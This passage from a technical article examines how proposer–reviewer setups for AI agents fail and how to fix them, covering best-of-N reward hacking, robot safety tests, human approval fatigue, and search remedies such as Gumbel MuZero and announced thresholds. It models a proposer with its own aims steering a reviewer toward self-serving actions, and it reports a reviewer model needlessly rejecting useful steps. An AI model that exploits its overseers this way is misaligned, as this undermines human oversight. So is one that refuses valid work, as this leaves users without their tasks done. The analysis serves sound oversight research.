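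chance of a good choice = 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ

| Candidates | Good choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 32 | 19% |

Extra candidates help at first because the list is more likely to include a good action, but beyond some point they mainly raise the chance of including a bad action that fools the reviewer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, an incorrect answer can get the top score more often as the number of samples grows, even when incorrect answers score lower on average.

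Purely random mistakes have a milder effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a small model answer mathematics problems 32 times each. A single answer was correct 21% of the time, and a perfect reviewer choosing among the 32 picked a correct one 77% of the time. Reversing 10% of the reviewer's verdicts at random lowered this to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%. At 50%, the verdicts carried no information, and accuracy fell to the 21% of a single answer but never below it.

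In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an imperfect reviewer on the actions of a simulated robot. At each decision, the proposer sampled up to 75 short sequences of movements, and the reviewer simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added one of three errors to the reviewer's simulation: objects misplaced by about ten centimetres in each direction, a robot arm that responded too strongly, or one that responded too weakly.

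| Tasks | Reviewer's simulation | Candidates | Safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | Accurate | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% |
| All 60 | Three errors, averaged | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% |
| Hardest tasks near people | Arm responds too strongly | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% |
| Handing over a soda | Objects misplaced | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% |

Despite the errors, 75 candidates gave slightly better results on average than one. Khattar and colleagues picked the last two rows because they show the decline clearly, and the soda result fell from five successes in ten attempts to one. The extra candidates therefore do harm on some tasks, but this isn't typical of all tasks.

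Another test shows more directly how the harm arises. The researchers took recorded decisions involving misplaced objects, with 75 saved candidates for each, and applied a rule that chose only among actions the reviewer predicted to be safe. The rule chose an unsafe action 95 times when given the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 times when given all 75. No filter based on the reviewer's predictions could have removed these actions, because the reviewer had predicted that all of them were safe.

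Always choosing the highest-scoring candidate was part of the problem. When the reviewer's simulated arm responded too strongly, a random choice weighted towards high scores raised safe completion with 75 candidates from 47.8% to 52.2%. K2-Horizon succeeded slightly less often with eight candidates than with four, perhaps for a similar reason, though the difference could also be chance.

### A proposer with different aims

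The misleading candidates described so far reached the list by accident, but a proposer with its own aims could choose candidates that serve them. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in their 1978 agenda-setter model, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can only accept it or keep a known fallback.

Suppose outcomes lie on a scale, where the reviewer's ideal is 5 and the fallback is 2. The reviewer accepts anything from 2 to 8, because nothing in that range is further from 5 than the fallback. A proposer that prefers 10 therefore offers 8, the acceptable outcome closest to its own ideal. The reviewer gains nothing, because 8 is as far from 5 as 2 is.

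The worse the fallback is for the reviewer, the more power the proposer has. If the fallback were 4, the reviewer would accept only outcomes from 4 to 6, and the proposer would offer 6. If it were 0, the proposer could get the full 10. An agent that has nearly run out of time may have a similarly bad fallback, because rejecting a poor action could mean failing the task.

The result assumes that the reviewer cares only about distance from its ideal, accepts when indifferent, and knows where each proposal leads. It also assumes that the proposer makes one offer and knows both the reviewer's ideal and the fallback. If the proposer were unsure of the ideal, it might offer something closer to 5 to avoid rejection. If the reviewer couldn't predict outcomes well, it might accept a proposal that leads to 10, thinking it leads to 6.

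A longer list doesn't help if the same proposer controls all of it. The proposer can offer 8, 9 and 10, and the reviewer will again end up with 8 or the fallback. A second proposer with opposite aims would help more. If the first offers 8, the second can win with 3, which is closer to the reviewer's ideal of 5. The first can then win with 6, and the competition pushes the offers towards 5.

Letting the reviewer ask for more proposals may not help either. If both sides know which round is the last, the proposer can offer 8 in that round and the reviewer will accept it, so rejecting 8 earlier gains the reviewer nothing. The reviewer does better if it can add its own option, because it can then add 5.

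This model describes what a proposer could gain and isn't evidence that current agents behave this way. But conflicting aims do exist in tool directories, where, as Wang points out, providers describe their own tools and gain traffic whenever an agent calls one.

### Human reviewers

A person who approves an agent's actions often has the same limited choice, because approval requests, like those from Claude Duet, usually show one action to accept or refuse. The person can check that action but may never think of a better one.

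People also have limited attention. Help Net Security quotes Anthropic's warning about approval fatigue: "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Suppose someone can carefully check 20 requests a day and approves the rest without reading them. If the agent makes 100 requests in a day, a harmful one placed at random among them has an 80% chance of being approved unread.

Asking less often leaves more time for each request, but it also lets more actions proceed without a person's approval. Duet always asks before certain actions, including making payments and creating accounts, and Anthropic plans to keep adjusting how often it asks about others.

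## What can be done to widen or correct what the reviewer sees?

A longer list can include an action that was missing, but it helps little when the proposer gives that action a very low weight. Game-playing programs search for underrated actions more directly, and some of their methods could work in other agents. Agents built on language models can also let the reviewer reject the list or add to it. When the list already contains a good action, the remedy is to change what the reviewer sees alongside it.

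### Altering good candidates

DORA, the Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2021, learned by playing against itself without any human games. (It is unrelated to the DORA system for text games described earlier.) Training can't reinforce a good action that the proposer never samples, so DORA looks for such actions at every turn:

1. The proposer samples many possible actions (full sets of orders) for each player, and the program keeps the most probable ones.
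2. The program computes an approximate Nash equilibrium among these candidates, which means that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Diplomacy needs this step because all players move at once. A second network estimates the value of each resulting position.
3. The program takes one of the player's likeliest actions in the equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to the player's units around it. It repeats this to build a large pool of altered actions.
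4. It finds the altered action that does best against the other players' equilibrium strategies. If that action beats the player's current expected result by more than a small margin, the program adds it to the candidates and computes the equilibrium again.
5. After a limited number of rounds, training moves the proposal weights towards the final equilibrium, so the proposer becomes more likely to suggest the new action itself.

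The proposal weight affects only which actions enter the list. After that, the equilibrium depends on the estimated values.

Altering neighbouring units works because their orders often have to fit together. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is strong unless Austria finds one of two actions. A random set of orders would match one of them about once in a million tries. But if a candidate is wrong only in the orders of two neighbouring units, each with 26 valid orders, a random change to both is correct once in 676 tries, once the program has picked the right place on the map.

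The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. They used Elo, a rating based on game results, to compare three ways of training.

| Actions added during training | Elo | Expected score against the first version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 927 | 50% |
| Best of a random pool | 956 | 54% |
| Best of a pool of local changes | 1023 | 63% |

Each rating has a standard error of 13 points. The gain from random additions could therefore be due to chance, but the gain from local changes is about five times its standard error. These errors reflect the number of test games and don't cover differences between training runs. Local changes also helped when the program added them only during play. For one finished model, they raised the score against an identical opponent from 50% to 59%, while the score with random additions was 48%.

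The final version of DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. But it still missed strong actions. An opponent trained to beat it won 90.5% of their games. When DORA also searched for extra actions during play, the opponent won 85.8%.

DORA did worse in the full seven-player game. One copy playing against six copies of an earlier program trained on human games scored 11%, when an equal share would be 14%. This is probably because DORA had learned conventions that other players don't share, a problem that better candidate actions wouldn't fix. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by keeping the program's play close to human play.

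DORA's method needs an exact simulator and a way to estimate the value of thousands of altered actions with little computation. A coding agent usually has neither. Local changes also produce only actions similar to the existing candidates. In the failing-test example, they might turn an edit of one function into an edit of another, but they would be unlikely to produce a proposal to read the log.

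### Adding noise to the proposal weights

AlphaZero-style programs use a simpler method during training. They add random noise to the proposal weights at the root, which is the position where the search starts. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the formula for KataGo, an open-source Go program:

new weight = 0.75 × proposal weight + 0.25 × noise

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a total of 1 at random among the legal moves. A setting called α controls how even the split is, and a small α puts most of the noise on a few moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* uses a smaller α for games with more legal moves: 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. On an empty Go board, about two moves per search each receive more than a tenth of the noise.

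Suppose a move with a weight of 0.001 receives a fifth of the noise, which raises its weight to about 0.05. In the earlier two-move example with c = 1.5, the search would then first examine the move after about 100 simulations instead of about 162,000. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, which would be enough to examine this move only with the noise.

A particular Go move gets that much noise in only about one search in 1,000. That is often enough to matter over AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go, but it would rarely correct any one decision. Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela doesn't use noise outside training. Noise at the root also doesn't help an underrated move deeper in the search.

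In informal tests, Wu also found that a good move could get a poor first evaluation, after which the search dropped it. KataGo therefore gives each root move that the search has tried a minimum number of simulations:

minimum = √(2 × new weight × simulations so far)

A move with a new weight of 0.05 would get about nine simulations out of 800.

Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, and a program that trains on its simulation counts would learn to favour them. KataGo removes the extra simulations from the training data unless the search found the move to be good. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) likewise identifies slower learning as a drawback of noise.

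The noise does the most harm when the search is short. *BRExIt* (2022), which trains game-playing agents to model their opponents, left the noise out because 50 simulations were too few to correct for it. With many hundreds, the search's evaluations would outweigh the noise. This method is therefore a poor fit for an agent that can run only a few simulations per step.

### Sampling without repeats

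In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) replaced the noise with a sampling method that works with very small budgets. Their opening example shows how a shortlist can do harm. The proposer gives three actions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actions' values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the proposer alone earns 0.2 on average, while a perfect reviewer choosing between the two highest-weighted actions earns 0.

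Their program, Gumbel MuZero, chooses an action as follows:

1. For each action a, it draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the proposal weight P(a).
2. It keeps the n actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling n different actions from the proposer, one after another, without ever drawing the same one twice.
3. It searches these actions to estimate their values q(a), then picks the one with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any function that increases with value.

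With the random numbers g(a), choosing the action with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is equivalent to drawing one ordinary sample from the proposer, and step 2 always keeps that action. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice only to an action of equal or higher value. So if the value estimates are correct, the program does at least as well on average as the proposer alone. AlphaZero's noise lacks this guarantee because it can make even a perfect proposer worse.

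In the three-action example, a sample of two different actions includes the valuable one 49% of the time, so a perfect reviewer scores 0.49 on average. The next table shows how often the failing-test proposer would include reading the log, an action with a weight of 0.03.

| Samples | Independent samples | Samples without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 9% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% |
| 4 | 11% | 100% |

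The last figure is 100% only because the example has four actions. With two samples and a perfect reviewer, the agent would solve the task 53% of the time, compared with 41% for the proposer alone and 55% for a list of the top two. The guarantee rules out doing worse than the proposer alone, but a shortlist can still do better than sampling in some cases.

When the budget allows more than one simulation per action, the program drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the method to chemical engineering, with a budget of 200 simulations for 16 actions.

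| Round | Actions left | Simulations each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 |

Every sampled action gets at least three simulations, whatever its weight. AlphaZero's rule could leave a low-weight action with none.

Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. AlphaZero trains an action's weight towards zero if the search never examines it. Gumbel MuZero instead assigns an unexamined action the proposer's average value, so training doesn't lower the action's weight just because the search skipped it.

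On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with four or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again needed only two. With 400 simulations on full-size Go, Gumbel MuZero matched or outperformed MuZero, so most of its advantage is in short searches. On the 9×9 board, it learned more slowly when it sampled four candidate actions than when it sampled more.

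The condition about correct values matters in practice. In the video game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything relevant, the program did worse when it relied heavily on its value estimates and neglected the proposal weights. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), an extension, repeats the condition that value estimates must be reliable.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, allow for errors directly. They multiply each action's estimated advantage by

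τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in that estimate and τ² is the assumed variance of the true advantages. If the two are equal, an estimated advantage of 0.39 for reading the log would count as 0.195. An uncertain estimate therefore changes the proposal weight less. This update improved overall results when the researchers added it to Gumbel AlphaZero on 9×9 Go and chess.

Applying the method to language-model agents is harder, because it would have to avoid repeated actions and not merely repeated wordings.

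### Letting the reviewer reject the list

A "none of these" option lets the reviewer report that the list has no good action. MindAct needs this option because it splits 50 elements into ten groups of five. If only one element is correct, "None" is the right answer for nine of the groups in the first round.

A "None" option can also lead a reviewer to reject good actions. As MindAct's reviewer, GPT-3.5 picked the correct element on only about 20% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites, while the small model's first choice was right 27% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to answer "None" because it judged that the task couldn't be finished on the current page. This was often true, since most tasks span several pages, but it wasn't a reason to reject a useful next step. GPT-4 reached 42%, though on a smaller set of tasks and with shorter lists. Every version had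 the "None" option, so the comparison doesn't show how much the option lowered GPT-3.5's score.

Even a fairly good reviewer can make more needless rejections than useful ones. Suppose a correct action is on the list at 90% of steps, and the reviewer rejects 70% of the lists without one and 10% of the lists with one. It then rejects 7% of all lists correctly and 9% needlessly.

Rejecting a list of proposals helps only if the next list contains a better action. In WAC, the web agent described earlier, new proposals added only one solved task out of 56. Sampling again from an unchanged proposer is also a slow way to find a better action. In the failing-test example, a second set of eight samples raises the chance of seeing the log action from 22% to 39%. If the proposer were barred from rerunning the test or editing the function, the log action's probability would rise from 0.03 to 0.2, and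 eight new samples would include it 83% of the time.

### Letting the reviewer add or rewrite a candidate

A reviewer that has found a fault in a candidate may be able to correct it. In September 2026, Tomihari and Ichikawa tested this idea, which they call LLM-as-an-Improver, on code and reasoning problems. One model both writes and reviews complete answers:

1. The model writes criteria for a good answer before it sees any candidates.
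2. It scores the candidates against the criteria and picks a winner.
3. If the best score is below 0.5, or if three or more important judgements remain unresolved, the model writes three new candidates. These are a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach.
4. The system removes duplicates and invalid answers. For code, it also removes programs that fail the public tests.
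5. The model chooses again among the original winner and the remaining new candidates.

The researchers compared this with a reviewer that could only choose from the original list. Across two models and eight benchmarks, the new method did better in nine of 16 cases, equally well in four and worse in three. Its largest gain was four percentage points, and each result comes from a single run.

The results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, show where the gains came from. Each problem began with five candidates. The last three rows of the table compare the number of correct answers with the number from the reviewer that could only choose among the candidates.

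| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct original candidate | 117 | 215 |
| Of these, solved with an added candidate | 18 | 7 |
| Change on problems with some correct candidates | −4 | +4 |
| Change on problems with only correct candidates | 0 | −1 |
| Net change | +14 | +10 |

Better selection could not have solved the 18 and seven problems in the second row. But Gemma also got 18 problems wrong that had a correct original candidate, so its total only equalled the score of a perfect reviewer limited to the original list.

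Even with the additional work, review took 109 seconds per problem on LiveCodeBench with Gemma, compared with 156 for the reviewer that could only choose. However, the two methods ran under different conditions, and both took far longer than the 40 seconds needed to write the original five candidates.

The benefit may be smaller for an agent's individual steps, because an agent usually has to choose a command before it knows the result, whereas Tomihari and Ichikawa could run new programs on public tests before choosing one. The gains of the Agent-Editing World Model described earlier are more direct evidence, because its reviewer replaced weak actions during agents' runs.

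In the most thorough version of this remedy, the reviewer generates its own action at every step, as LEAP's slow model does, but it then has to do all the work it would do without a proposer.

### Using several proposers

A second proposer helps if it tends to suggest actions that the first one misses. Suppose the original proposer gives reading the log a weight of 0.03 and another model gives it 0.30. Eight independent samples from the original proposer include that action 22% of the time, while four from each model include it 79% of the time. The reviewer has no extra work because there are still eight candidates. If the second model also gave the action a weight of 0.03, the mixed set would include it only 22% of the time.

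The clearest measured gains come from the recommender systems described earlier, in which many weak proposers covered different items and joint training usually improved the results. The studies of terminal and coding agents by Kang, Bhandari, Zou and their colleagues drew each candidate set from a single proposer, so they don't measure the benefit of using several.

Running several models takes more compute when each must process the whole history, because they can't share stored text as samples from one model can. A weaker second proposer may also fill some of the list with poor actions.

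### Hiding reasons and scores

Blind review hides information that might mislead the reviewer, such as the proposer's reasoning, its weights and any earlier scores, but leaves the list of candidates unchanged. Kang et al. and Bhandari et al. both hide the reasoning, but neither team's main results isolate the effect of hiding it.

In Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, the model writes its criteria before it sees the candidates, knows the finalists only as A and B, and compares them in both orders. If it prefers whichever candidate comes first, the two verdicts favor different candidates and the preference largely cancels out. This requires a second comparison for each pair. The researchers tested these three measures only as part of the whole method.

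The best measured gain from a similar idea comes from Andrade and colleagues' two-step judge. When supervising a web agent, it added eight points over an ordinary judge and used about 50% more tokens. Neither judge read the agent's reasoning, so the gain comes from describing good behaviour before seeing the run, not from hiding text.

Hiding information from the reviewer can also remove something useful. If the VEGAS reviewer had neither the camera image nor the proposer's description of the scene, it would have very little information about the room. The Beam Rider result suggests that proposal weights can be informative too, particularly when the reviewer's own estimates are poor. A system can hide the weights from the reviewer and still use them afterwards, for example to break ties.

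### Announcing in advance what the reviewer will accept

None of these measures is enough if the proposer has its own aims and controls the whole list. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study a rule for this situation. One of their examples is a regulator that must approve or refuse a merger the companies propose.

In their model, the proposer examines n options drawn independently from a known distribution and shows the reviewer one. Each option has two nonnegative values, one for the reviewer and one for the proposer. Before the search, the reviewer announces a threshold and commits to accepting any option worth at least that much to it. If no option meets the threshold, both get 0.

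A suitable threshold always secures at least half of what the reviewer could expect if it saw all n options and took the best. One such threshold, θ, is the median of the best option's value, which the best of n draws exceeds half the time. The proof is short if values vary continuously.

1. At least one option is acceptable with probability ½. The proposer then offers an acceptable option, so the reviewer gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 on average.
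2. Whenever a particular option is acceptable, there is at least a ½ chance that none of the others is. The proposer must then offer that option, and the reviewer gets all of its value above θ.
3. The reviewer therefore gets, on average, at least half of the amount by which the best option exceeds θ.

Together, these two parts come to at least half of the best option's expected value, whatever the proposer wants.

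Suppose the proposer examines eight options whose values to the reviewer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best is worth 0.89 on average. The table shows what the reviewer would get if the proposer's preferences were unrelated to the reviewer's and if they were exactly opposed.

| Threshold | Unrelated preferences | Opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
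| 0.92 (the median of the best) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The median rule gives a little more than half of 0.89 in both cases. When preferences are merely unrelated, it does slightly worse than accepting everything, because the proposer has nothing to offer half the time. A lower threshold does much better in that case, but finding it requires knowing more about the distribution.

The guarantee rises to about 63% if the two sides' values are independent and vary continuously. If the reviewer can also see how much the proposer would gain, it can demand more from options that greatly benefit the proposer. With very many options, this raises the guarantee to about 75%.

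This result differs from the agenda-setter model described earlier because the reviewer commits to a rule. In the earlier model, the reviewer's ideal was 5 and its fallback was 2, so a proposer that wanted 10 could offer 8. If the reviewer could commit to accepting only outcomes from 4 to 6, the proposer would offer 6. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove that asking for a longer list, or any other kind of message, can't achieve more than a single proposal does with a well-chosen rule.

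An agent's reviewer would have trouble meeting some of the theorem's assumptions. It must judge accurately what an option is worth, know roughly how many options the proposer examined, and be willing to end up with nothing. The last condition is a serious drawback if refusing an action means failing the task. The theorem describes an idealised search, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg didn't test it on AI systems.

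### Matching the remedy to the fault

The remedies fall mainly into those that supply missing actions and those that correct the way a list misleads.

| Remedy | Supplies missing actions | Corrects misleading presentation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering good candidates | Yes, near existing ones | No | Many extra evaluations |
| Root noise | Yes, during training | No | Wasted simulations |
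| Sampling without repeats | Yes | Removes duplicates | Needs reliable values |
| "None" option | Only reveals the gap | No | Needless rejections |
| New proposals | Sometimes | No | More calls and delay |
| Reviewer adds candidates | Yes | No | More writing and new errors |
| Several proposers | Yes, if they differ | Partly, if their aims differ | More reading |
| Blind review | No | Yes | Lost information |
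| Announced threshold | No | Limits self-serving offers | Sometimes no action |

The wrong kind of remedy can waste most of the effort. In the earlier diagnostic example, Agent A's reviewer already chose well, so blind review could add at most five points. Agent B's reviewer was weak. Extra candidates could add at most ten points even if the reviewer got every new case right, and they would also give it more wrong actions to choose from.
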